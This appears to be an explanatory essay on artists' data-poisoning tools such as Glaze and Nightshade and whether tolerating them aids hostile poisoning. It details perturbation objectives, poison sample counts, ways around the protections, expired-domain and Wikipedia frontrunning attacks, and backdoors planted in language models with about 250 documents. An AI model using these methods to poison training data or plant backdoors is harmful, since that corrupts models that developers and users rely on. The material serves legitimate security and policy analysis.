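# Protective data poisoning and the integrity of AI training data

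## What protective poisoning is and which norms it might weaken

Data poisoning means placing altered or false material where a developer will use it to train an AI model, in order to change what the model learns. Security researchers have long studied it as a form of attack. More recently, artists and website owners have begun using it against AI companies. Protective poisoning is data poisoning by creators or site owners who want to deter or punish unauthorised training on their own material. Hostile poisoning is data poisoning meant to harm a model's users or the public, or to steer the model for the poisoner's gain.

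Mignon Zakuga illustrates book covers and makes art for video games. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, she describes losing potential clients to AI-generated images, many of which resembled her own dark, ethereal style. She now runs each picture through two University of Chicago programs before uploading it, first Nightshade and then Glaze. Nightshade changes the pixels in ways that people hardly notice but that lead a model to mistake the picture for something else. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that the artist chooses the strength of the change and confirms a one-word tag for the main subject, such as "car", which should also appear in a caption or near the image. A model trained on the altered picture then drifts towards a different subject, such as a cow. Altering a picture can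 take hours on a slow computer. Nightshade's makers call it "a poison attack" and advise artists not to label the altered pictures, since developers could then find them and filter them out.

One treated picture will not change a large model. The worry is about the practice as a whole, and by mid-2025 people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined total of almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Zakuga and a hostile poisoner have different motives, but both put disguised material on the web so that a stranger's model learns something false. If the public, universities and courts come to accept this, hostile poisoning might become easier, more common or harder to punish. Acceptance might also make no difference, because propagandists and fraudsters don't need an artist's example.

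### How strangers' pages become training data

A web-scale corpus is a training dataset of millions or billions of items that software collects automatically from the public web. This software, called a crawler, follows links from page to page and stores what it finds. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. They then filter the raw pages into a dataset, a step called curation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence for text in *Anti-AI in the Wild*: software extracts the main text of each page, identifies the language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. They ran the output of poisoning tools through four public versions of this process and found that it keeps or drops documents according to their format, without checking whether the content is correct.

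Image datasets are assembled in a similar way. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the tool, puts the training sets of well-known image generators at 500 million to 5 billion pictures, each paired with the text attached to it on a web page. Collectors typically use an automated model to remove only the pairs whose text is insufficient or does not match the picture.

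Nobody could check all of a large model's training text by hand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text. Developers therefore assume, mostly correctly, that people write pages for other people and have no reason to deceive a machine. They are also trusting people other than the pages' owners, because visitors may be able to add text to pages that carry comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that 3.4% of 181,857 pages scanned from Common Crawl carried comments.

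### A scale of practices

Protective poisoning is one of several practices people use to keep AI developers from taking their work or to penalize those who do. These practices differ in what people alter and who can be harmed.

| Practice | What the person alters | Who can get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking crawlers | Nothing; the site asks crawlers to stay out or refuses them | The developer, who gets less data |
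| Cloaking (Glaze, Mist) | Their own images | Someone who tries to copy that artist's style |
| Poisoning one's own work (Nightshade) | Their own images | The developer and everyone who uses the model |
| Crawler tarpits (Nepenthes, Iocaine) | Their own site, by adding endless generated pages | The crawler's operator, and the model's users if the pages reach training data |
| Serving false text to crawlers (Poison Fountain) | What their site returns to a crawler | The developer and everyone who uses the model |
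| Planting false material in shared repositories (Slopinator) | A place where other people work | The developer, the model's users and anyone who picks up the material directly |

Blocking is the most common and least contentious of these. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

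Glaze and Nightshade are meant to affect different people, though journalists often call both cloaking tools. Glaze, which is a cloaking tool, is aimed at a person who takes a copy of a model and trains it further on perhaps 10 or 20 pictures by one artist. If the cloak works, that person gets a bad imitation and nobody else is affected. Nightshade targets the base model, which a company trains and everybody shares, and Shan and colleagues state that it should alter the model's behaviour for all users.

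Tarpits are harder to place on the scale because their main target is the crawler's time and bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into an ordinary test site and into a copy of the tarpit Iocaine. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in the tarpit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Tarpit pages need not be false. Cloudflare fills its maze with real scientific facts unrelated to the site, because the company did not want to add to misinformation online. These pages waste as much of a crawler's effort as nonsense would, and a model trained on them would learn nothing untrue from them.

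The material in the last two rows is false by design. Poison Fountain is a service that supplies site owners with plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. Slopinator packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to the code-sharing site GitHub. It is hard to see whose work those uploads protect. Programmers who copy the code get the errors too, although a supporter could say that the uploads punish AI companies in general.

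Most discussion of these tools is about the milder ones. In posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026, Zhang and colleagues counted 465 mentions of Nightshade, 446 of Glaze, 64 of Poison Fountain and two of Slopinator. The counts partly reflect the tools' ages, since Glaze dates from 2023 and Poison Fountain from December 2025.

### Where the integrity norm comes from

An integrity norm is a shared expectation, written or not, that people do not deliberately corrupt data that others rely on. For web data, the norm has no single source, and its sources are weaker than critics of poisoning might like.

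The oldest of these norms is crawler etiquette. A site can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should not visit. The file doesn't guarantee that the pages are honest, but it suggests a rough bargain in which a crawler that obeys it can expect ordinary treatment. Some of the tools break that bargain. When Zhang and colleagues inspected the public Nepenthes site, they found that its robots.txt left the maze open to crawlers, so a crawler that obeyed the file would still enter it. Poison Fountain's server returned generated content even in response to a request for robots.txt. A tarpit that listed its maze as off limits would catch only crawlers that ignored the rules, and its owner would have a much stronger defense against the charge of sabotage.

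Research ethics gives limited guidance on this point. Shan and colleagues had an ethics board approve their user study, and they told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it, as is customary in security research. The team also released a working poisoning tool to the public. The board's approval does not settle whether researchers should do that, because this kind of board protects the people who take part in a study.

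Official security guidance is the most explicit source. Vassilev and colleagues class data poisoning as an attack, and for generative AI they list it under both availability violations (the system stops working properly) and integrity violations (it gives wrong outputs). They sort attacks by the attacker's technical goal, access and knowledge, so Nightshade falls within their taxonomy even if its users have a fair grievance. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise treats poisoned data as the work of malicious actors.

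Neither document is a rule for artists, however. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal standard. The joint guidance addresses organisations that use AI, and its advice is in effect not to trust the web. The agencies warn that crawled datasets have "no trusted curators to detect malicious edits". They hold whoever uses the data responsible for keeping bad material out, and recommend that organisations without the means to check should not use crawled data for now. This is weak support for the claim that developers are entitled to honest pages, and better evidence that security professionals regard poisoning as wrong but expect it anyway.

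### The norm that creators cite

Creators who poison their work usually respond by appealing to a different norm, consent, which means that nobody should train on a person's work without permission. They say developers broke that norm first.

A recent case shows why artists who poison their work have little faith in asking scrapers to stay away. Cara, an art platform with 1.5 million registered users, carries "NoAI" tags telling scrapers to keep out. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that people still scraped it three times in August 2026. The first scraper took more than 12 million images, which cost the platform's founder, the photographer Zhang Jingna, a few thousand dollars in server fees. He had thought the pictures were fair game, but he apologised and took the data down when he saw how hurt the artists were. A copycat posted another set on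 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and it was still there in late August despite many takedown requests.

Shan and colleagues argue that opt-out lists and robots.txt are voluntary, that smaller AI companies have no incentive to respect them, and that outsiders cannot reliably find out who does. But the consent norm is also disputed. Defenders of the Cara scrapes said that anyone who posts in public should expect others to use the material. In July 2026, Singapore's data protection regulator issued guidelines allowing organisations developing generative AI to scrape publicly available data without consent.

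Nightshade's creator compares it to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge (The Week, *Nightshade*). The comparison suits Glaze better, because hot sauce burns the thief, whereas a poisoned base model gives wrong pictures to everyone who uses it, most of whom took nothing. In Keegan's (2023) *Meet Nightshade*, Shawn Shan, lead author of the Nightshade paper, acknowledged that there might be "some collateral damage" but thought it worth accepting, given how little power artists have. He also compared Nightshade to digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts how people can use a copy of a work. He said DRM had protected copyright but had also often been misused.

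A developer who ignored an opt-out has weak grounds to complain about the pictures' effect on the model. But the two norms do not simply cancel out, because the model's users can still complain, and so can a developer who had permission.

### What "tolerated" means

People who say that society tolerates protective poisoning may mean any of three things.

The weakest evidence of approval is that nobody prosecutes or sues. That can happen because the act is lawful, but also because victims cannot trace the damage or do not think it worth a lawyer's fee.

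Social approval is a stronger sense, and there is direct evidence of it. In *Warning*, Nover introduces data poisoning as a kind of cyberattack but says a few lines later that it "isn't all bad", citing Nightshade. The US National Science Foundation and a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to fund the Nightshade research, although funding a study does not mean endorsing the use of its results. Even opponents seem relaxed about such tools. Zhang and colleagues found 14 posts critical of cloaking, poisoning or tarpit tools in Reddit communities that support AI. Six expressed doubt that the tools work, two said that artists are free to use them, and none objected in principle. Nearly all the posts in that group concerned image tools, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to Poison Fountain.

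The strongest sense is legal protection, in which the law would give creators a right to poison their work or forbid developers to remove the poison. Anti-circumvention law, which prohibits bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, could provide the basis for forbidding removal. A country might tolerate Nightshade in the first two senses without ever giving it legal protection.

### Four routes from toleration to hostile poisoning

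People were poisoning training data years before Nightshade. The first real-world case that Vassilev and colleagues list dates from 2016, when Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day. Evidence of poisoning therefore doesn't prove that tolerating protective poisoning caused it. A critic has to show that this tolerance adds to the existing threat, which it might do in four ways.

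Hostile poisoners could gain new abilities from the tools and methods that artists use openly. A hostile campaign that reused an artist's tool, or depended on a technique first published for artists, would be evidence of this. If attackers already had methods that needed fewer resources and worked at least as well, they would gain little from artists' tools and methods.

Approval of poisoning for a good cause could lead people with other causes to justify their own poisoning. The best evidence for this would be poisoners who cite artists who use Nightshade as a precedent, or an experiment in which hearing about Nightshade made people more lenient towards sabotage. Evidence against it would be that communities that approve of Nightshade condemn false text and planted code, or that hostile poisoners are spies and fraudsters who feel no need to justify themselves.

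When protective poison is common, it could provide cover for hostile poison, and an attacker who is caught could claim to be a protester. If so, filters should miss more hostile material when protective material is also present, or investigators should be unable to tell the two apart. The opposite is just as possible, since developers who encounter a lot of harmless poison may build better filters and catch more hostile poison.

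Legal rules written to protect artists who poison their work could also protect hostile poisoners, or stop developers from cleaning their data. There would be more reason for concern if a statute or court ruling were broad enough to cover both artists and hostile poisoners, or if a hostile poisoner used one to escape liability. There would be less if courts distinguished the two groups by intent and harm, or if exceptions let developers remove poison for security reasons.

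## How protective poisoning works and what it shares with hostile poisoning

The risk that attackers will learn from protective poisoning depends on how much of an artist's tool would also help someone harm a model's users. Glaze and Nightshade are the best cases to study because their makers published the methods and measured the results.

Both tools exploit the way an image generator represents pictures. A component called a feature extractor turns each picture into a long list of numbers describing its content and look. These numbers act as coordinates in a "feature space". Pictures that look alike usually have nearby coordinates, but not always. A person can alter a picture so slightly that viewers hardly notice, yet move it a long way in feature space. Researchers call such a change a perturbation.

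### Glaze: shifting a style

Glaze is meant to stop people who fine-tune an image generator (train it further) on one artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that this fine-tuning takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A model fine-tuned on pictures cloaked with Glaze learns a style different from the artist's.

Glaze first chooses that target style. It measures the distance in feature space between the artist's work and the work of many other artists, then picks at random from those that are moderately far away. A target close to the artist's own style would achieve little, since few viewers would notice if a model confused, for example, Impressionism with Fauvism.

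Glaze then makes a copy of the picture in the target style, with the same subject and composition, and uses it only as a guide for altering the original. Earlier cloaking tools, built to defeat facial recognition, shifted all of a picture's features, and the Glaze team found that this had too little effect on style. Because the copy differs from the original mainly in style, shifting the original's features towards those of the copy concentrates the permitted change on style.

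The last step is to compute the perturbation. Written in a notation that fits both tools, the program solves this problem:

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(a)) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture and δ (delta) is the perturbation, so x + δ is the picture the artist posts. F is the feature extractor. The anchor, a, is the picture whose position in feature space is the target. In Glaze, it is the repainted copy. D is the distance between two positions, |δ| is how visible the change is to a person, and p is the limit on that visibility. The program searches for the change that brings the posted picture closest to the anchor in feature space while staying under the limit. It estimates visibility with LPIPS, a score that approximates how different two images look to people.

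The limit is a compromise with the artists. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed would post pictures altered at p = 0.05, but only about a third would accept p = 0.2, where anyone can see the change. At the lower setting, artists judged that Glaze had prevented imitation in about 93% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for unprotected pictures. When the artist could cloak only a quarter of the pictures in the copyist's training set, the figure was still 87%.

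Glaze needs that large share. When its makers tried the same cloaks against a base model, they needed about 800 pictures for a successful attack, only slightly fewer than with ordinary mislabelled pictures. Glaze would therefore be a poor choice for damaging a widely used model.

### Nightshade: shifting a concept

Nightshade solves the same problem with a different anchor. To corrupt the concept "dog", the program picks an unrelated concept, such as "cat", and has an open image generator produce typical pictures of cats. It then perturbs ordinary pictures of dogs, moving each one towards a cat picture in feature space. The result still looks like a dog and has a truthful caption, but its features are those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pairs starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

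A much cruder attack also works, and it needs no special software. Anyone can post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues tried this first in their Nightshade research. They added 500 mislabelled pictures per concept to the training data of a small model, and human judges then rated 82% of its pictures of that concept as wrong. With 1,000, they rated 98% as wrong. But an automated check of whether captions match pictures caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs, while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones.

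Nightshade disguises its pictures to get past that check, which caught only 47% of them at the same error rate. Each picture also does more damage. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects on a model partly cancel out, while Nightshade's all push the model in the same direction because their captions concentrate on a single word and their anchors are all typical examples of one destination.

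The team tested Nightshade on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three (Stable Diffusion V2, its successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the team updated them with 100,000 new pictures to imitate how companies refresh their models. They attacked 121 concepts, both objects and art styles. To score an attack, they generated 1,000 pictures of the concept with the model and counted how many an automatic classifier assigned to something else. For clean models, this was less than 8% of the pictures.

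With 50 poisoned pictures, the failure rate rose to between 70 and 80%, and with 200 it was above 84%. Many of the outputs counted as correct were also bad, including one of a dog with six legs. At 50 poisoned pictures, human judges found only 20% of these supposedly correct outputs usable.

An artist cannot know which model will train on a picture, so the researchers also computed perturbations with one model and used them against another. With 200 poisoned pictures, these attacks succeeded 72 to 90% of the time. The researchers also poisoned Stable Diffusion V2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on another 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

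### Why so few pictures are enough

These counts surprised people because older research had suggested much larger ones. To do general damage to an image classifier, an attacker typically has to poison about 20% of its training data. For a model trained on a billion pictures, that would be about 200 million.

Shan and colleagues argued that the amount of poison should be compared with the number of pictures of the targeted concept, not with the whole dataset, because a model learns what a dog looks like mainly from pictures of dogs. Most concepts have few pictures, which the researchers call concept sparsity. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total.

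The model trained from scratch had a million training pictures, including an average of 2,260 related to each targeted concept. If 100 poisoned pictures are added for one concept, they make up about 4% of that concept's pictures (100 out of 2,360), but only 0.01% of the whole dataset. If 500 mislabelled pictures are added instead, they make up 18% of the concept's pictures, which is close to the old 20% rule. Concept sparsity alone therefore explains why crude mislabelling works at all, and Nightshade's optimisation cuts the required share to a few percent.

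The number of poisoned pictures needed still grows with the number of clean ones. On average, the team needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to a concept. LAION-Aesthetic has about 72,000 pictures for "alien" and its near-synonyms, so poisoning that concept would take about 1,400. "Dragon", with about 620,000 related pictures, would take roughly 12,500. These figures are extrapolated from a small model, but they suggest that poisoning a large model trained from scratch would take thousands of pictures.

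The much lower counts for SDXL come from a setting that favours the poisoner. In an update of 100,000 pictures, a concept that appears in 0.04% of them has about 40 clean examples, so 100 poisoned ones outnumber them. If a company updated its model with 50 million pictures, the same 100 would probably be too diluted to have much effect.

Damage also spreads beyond the targeted word. A model represents words with similar meanings, such as "dog", "puppy" and "husky", by similar numbers, so corrupting what it learns about one also affects the others. With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack on SDXL succeeded 96% of the time on the targeted concept, 94% on the concepts closest to it, 36% on loosely related ones and 5% on distant ones. The last figure is no worse than a clean model's error rate. Damage can also spread through association as well as similar meaning. Poisoning "fantasy art" corrupted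 pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, but not those in Van Gogh's style.

This spread helps artists because a developer cannot avoid the poison by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in users' requests, but it also widens the harm to users.

Enough separate attacks ruin a model altogether. After the team poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 pictures each, the model's output scored worse than that of an image generator from 2017, even for subjects that nobody had attacked. Alongside an update of 100,000 clean pictures, those 25,000 poisoned ones would make up a fifth of the new data, so ruining a whole model still seems to take about the share that the older research predicted.

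### What a hostile poisoner could reuse

Security researchers have studied backdoors more than any other form of hostile poisoning. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in a request or a small pattern in a picture. The figures for backdoors below come from earlier research that Shan and colleagues reviewed.

| | Glaze | Nightshade | Backdoor |
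|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Spoil copies of one artist's style | Make a model draw the wrong thing for a common word | Make a model misbehave on cue |
| Target | A model that a copyist fine-tunes | A base model that many people share | Any model the attacker can reach |
| Trigger | None | None; ordinary requests set it off | A secret word or pattern |
| Labels | The copyist supplies the captions | True captions on altered pictures | False labels, or true ones on altered data |
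| Scale | A large share of a few dozen pictures | About 2% of one concept's pictures | Over 5% of a classifier's data; half the data in one attack on an image generator |
| Knowledge needed | A public feature extractor | A public image generator | Sometimes control of the training process itself |

Nightshade is of limited use to a spy or fraudster because it has no trigger. A model that draws cows when people ask for cars is visibly broken, and its developer can return to an older version. A backdoor can go unnoticed in testing because testers don't know the trigger. An attacker who wants hidden influence would have to add a trigger, which Nightshade doesn't help with.

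Nightshade is better suited to open sabotage and to commercial steering. In one of the team's tests, mislabelled pictures turned "sport car" into "Tesla". The Nightshade paper suggests that an advertiser could do this deliberately, so that people who asked for luxury cars would get one brand. When Keegan asked Shawn Shan about this, Shan agreed that the technique probably had many uses. A carmaker that used it this way would be engaged in hostile poisoning, because it would be steering a shared model for its own gain.

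An attacker could easily reuse two ideas from protective poisoning. The first is to exploit concept sparsity by targeting a subject with few training examples instead of trying to outweigh the whole dataset. The second is to disguise the poison as a picture that matches its caption to a human eye but not in feature space. Shan and colleagues adapted this disguise from clean-label poisoning, an attack that other researchers had already developed against image classifiers, so a competent attacker could have learned it from the same literature. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, Shan's doctoral dissertation (2025), likewise presents Glaze and Nightshade as protection by means of adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on models and defences against them.

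Nightshade showed that the approach works on large image generators and added a finished program for people who cannot write code. The program matters more for the know-how route, but it is less flexible than the method. Someone who wanted a generator to draw one particular brand when asked for a sports car would need to control what the subject turns into as well as the subject tag, which probably means rebuilding the method from the paper.

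The disguise is also hard to use outside images. Software can slightly change millions of pixel values in a picture without anyone noticing, but changing a word in a sentence changes what people read. Glaze and Nightshade don't help a propagandist write the false text needed to make a chatbot repeat a falsehood.

Even for images, a hostile poisoner still has to get the poisoned pictures into the training data. In the experiments, the researchers put them there themselves. On the open web, an attacker must post the pictures where crawlers will find them, attach suitable captions and hope that enough survive curation.

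Ben Zhao, whose team built both tools, acknowledged in October 2023 that people might abuse the technique, but said they would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger, more powerful models. His comments appeared in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*.

That estimate agrees with the arithmetic above, but producing thousands of poisoned pictures is not very hard. Nightshade took an average of 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card in the team's tests, so 12,500 pictures would take about two weeks, though getting them into training data is harder. Zhao's argument also applies only to images, since a roughly constant number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model of any size.

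The same article, which Muffett (2023) reposted on the DropSafe blog, quoted a less reassuring view from Vitaly Shmatikov, a Cornell professor. He said researchers knew of no robust defences and that real attacks on modern models "could be just a matter of time". His remark about defences has since become less true of Nightshade.

### How well the protections hold

The first serious challenge to Glaze was IMPRESS, a removal method that Cao and colleagues published in 2023. It uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture into features and then rebuilds it. This process alters cloaked pictures more than clean ones, so IMPRESS searches for a small correction that lets the autoencoder rebuild a cloaked picture about as accurately as a clean one.

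Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the IMPRESS code on pictures by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, and got copies with obvious flaws. They argued that IMPRESS had done well in its original tests because those tests used Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model had already learned. They also objected to scoring the results with software that sorts pictures by genre, because it would still classify a very ugly cubist painting as cubist. The objection was fair, although the original Glaze evaluation had used a similar score alongside ratings by artists.

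Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, ran a test that met both objections. They protected pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and tried four ways of bypassing the protection. Human judges compared copies made from the protected pictures with copies made from unprotected ones. If protection had no effect, judges would prefer the copy from protected art half the time.

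The best single method, noisy upscaling, came close to that. It adds random noise to a picture, then runs the picture through a program that enlarges it and removes noise. The program repaints the details, replacing most of the cloak in the process. For the median artist, judges preferred the resulting copies more than 40% of the time, whichever tool had protected the pictures. The rates were nearly identical for historical and contemporary artists.

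Glaze also did badly when nobody tried to defeat it. Judges preferred copies from Glazed art about 30% of the time, whereas the Glaze team's evaluation implied at most 10%. Artists can't control which fine-tuning script a copyist uses, and Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to small variations between their script, a standard public one, and the Glaze team's.

One limit of the study is that its judges were paid crowd workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools that protect them. Protection also varied a lot between artists. But the study's main argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Artists have to protect a picture before someone downloads it and can't improve the protection on that copy afterwards, while the copyist can wait for a better removal method.

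In a public reply, the Glaze team accepted much of this. It confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 to resist it. It also pointed out that the method destroys some of the artist's own detail, especially in faces and textured work. Hönig and colleagues warn that weak tools give artists a false sense of security and may lead them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team draws a different conclusion, comparing its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are worth having even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated spam filter protects future mail, but an updated Glaze can't protect pictures that a copyist already has.

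In *GLEAN*, Kim and Woo (2024) trained a model to predict the perturbation in a Glazed picture and subtract it. Their 20 volunteers compared copies of Van Gogh's style and preferred the one made from original pictures 51% of the time, the one from cleaned pictures 40% and the one from Glazed pictures 9%. Kim and Woo tested only historical artists, so the Glaze team's complaint about IMPRESS also applies to *GLEAN*.

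In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mostly changed the training rather than the pictures. An image generator learns by removing noise from pictures, some slightly noisy and others almost entirely noise. They found that poison acts mainly on the less noisy ones. They compressed the pictures, trained only at high noise levels and made the model concentrate on the relevant part of each picture. Against six kinds of poison, the results were about as good as with clean data. Their method is for adapting a model to a handful of pictures, so we can infer little from it about Nightshade in a base model.

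LightShed, a system from researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio, can detect Nightshade's perturbations and remove them. It learned what the perturbations look like from publicly available treated pictures. In tests it detected pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, while the filters that Nightshade's makers had tried missed more than half of such pictures.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) helps to explain why detection works so well. Perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade follow the shapes in the picture and have regular patterns that software can learn, unlike random speckle. Using both tools on the same picture makes the patterns easier to detect, which is a problem for artists such as Mignon Zakuga who use one after the other.

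LightShed also weakens a common defence of Nightshade. Shan told Keegan that artists win even if companies filter out treated pictures, because the companies then don't train on them. That holds if companies discard the pictures, but a company that can clean them can train on them instead.

These weaknesses are mildly reassuring about the risk that hostile poisoners will borrow know-how from protective tools. If an attacker ran Nightshade, a known detector could recognise the resulting pictures almost every time. That would help only if developers used such detectors, and in 2023 Shan complained that companies revealed little about their defences. The published principles are more worrying than the program itself, because an attacker could use them to build a new perturbation that might evade a detector trained on Nightshade's patterns.

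This could change if the tools improve. The findings of LightShed and of Martin and colleagues are meant to help design stronger protection for artists. A perturbation that no detector could find would be very useful to artists and, for the same reason, to hostile poisoners.

### Closed code and its critics

The developers give their tools away but keep control of the code. The Glaze website says the program is not open source "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", meaning removal methods designed with knowledge of how the protection works. The policy is meant to stop people from removing cloaks from pictures, and any obstacle it creates for hostile poisoners is a side effect.

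In 2023 MIT Technology Review reported that the Nightshade team was making the tool open source, which would let others create their own versions, but Shan and colleagues later described the release as an app for Windows and Mac. Withholding the code makes the program harder to adapt for another purpose, but the published paper still sets out the objective and the main steps.

Glaze runs on the user's own computer and sends no pictures back to its developers. Artists have good reason to want that privacy, but it means the developers can't detect misuse, such as someone cloaking thousands of pictures for a different purpose.

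Secrecy more clearly hinders testing. Hönig and colleagues had the code for Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but the Glaze team was "unable to share" its own, so they had to test the program without seeing its code. The Glaze team did share its fine-tuning script, and comparing it with their own showed Hönig and colleagues how fragile the protection was.

Kim and Woo lacked the computing power to apply Glaze to a large collection of human art, which they estimated would take four to seven months on one graphics card, so they trained their removal tool on AI-generated pictures instead. They asked the Glaze team for a version that could run on cloud computers or for a set of treated pictures, but got no reply. They withheld their code pending a reply because they did not want to give copyists a way to remove the protection.

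Security researchers generally distrust protection that depends on secrecy, and these cases show why. Honest testers lose time and have to settle for weaker experiments. Attackers can still download Glaze and treat as many pictures as their computing power allows, and LightShed was trained on treated examples. Hönig and colleagues also note that artists cannot check how vulnerable their own work is.

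The developers' best answer is that even temporary protection is useful. A picture already online cannot get a better cloak, so each month without a working removal method protects somebody. The team also admits on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". But updates have been slow. In November 2026, the Glaze home page offered version 2.2, advertised as supporting newer graphics cards. The last release described there as resisting an attack was version 2.1, from 2024.

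Sharing code privately with evaluators would preserve most of that delay. The researchers who broke Glaze with IMPRESS and with noisy upscaling likewise shared their code with its developers.

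## How easy hostile poisoning of web data already is

Artists' tools can make hostile poisoning easier only if something currently makes it hard. An attacker has to get enough false material into a model's training data to change what the model does. An attacker who only wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood often doesn't need to poison the training data, because many chatbots search the web while they answer.

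### Getting into the dataset

Hundreds of papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses in how developers collected data from the web.

Publishers of image datasets usually release a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures themselves, for reasons of storage, privacy and copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anybody can buy one and put a different picture at the old address. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calls this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different things. The paper estimates that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M,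 about 40,000 pictures.

The team bought expired domains from ten datasets to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests and returned an error message each time. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

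The other weakness was in the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that AI developers use as training data. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would still contain the false text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method, which they called frontrunning, could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that.

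Dataset maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each picture, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download program. The team also told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had reviewed it.

However, the hash check also rejects pictures that websites have merely resized or recompressed, which they often do. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a developer who enforced the check would lose most of the dataset. Three datasets that came out after the paper had no hashes. Developers can't check Common Crawl this way, because nobody has a trusted original of the web to compare it with.

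The team also looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way and found none. The one suspicious domain in the 2018 dataset belonged to a speculator showing adverts. The team checked only two datasets and could have missed a careful attacker. Still, the attack had been possible for years at very little cost, which suggests that neither money nor skill was the main obstacle.

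### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples whether a language model is large or small. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

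The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The researchers intended the backdoor to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, because this behavior is harmless and easy to measure.

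With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. At the old figure of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

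Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The kind of behaviour the poison teaches probably matters too, because a secret trigger has no clean examples to compete with, while Nightshade's poison has to outweigh clean pictures of the same subject.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens to a commercial model. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves and did not test whether the backdoor survived realistic post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The researchers also warned that more complicated behaviours might need more poisoned documents.

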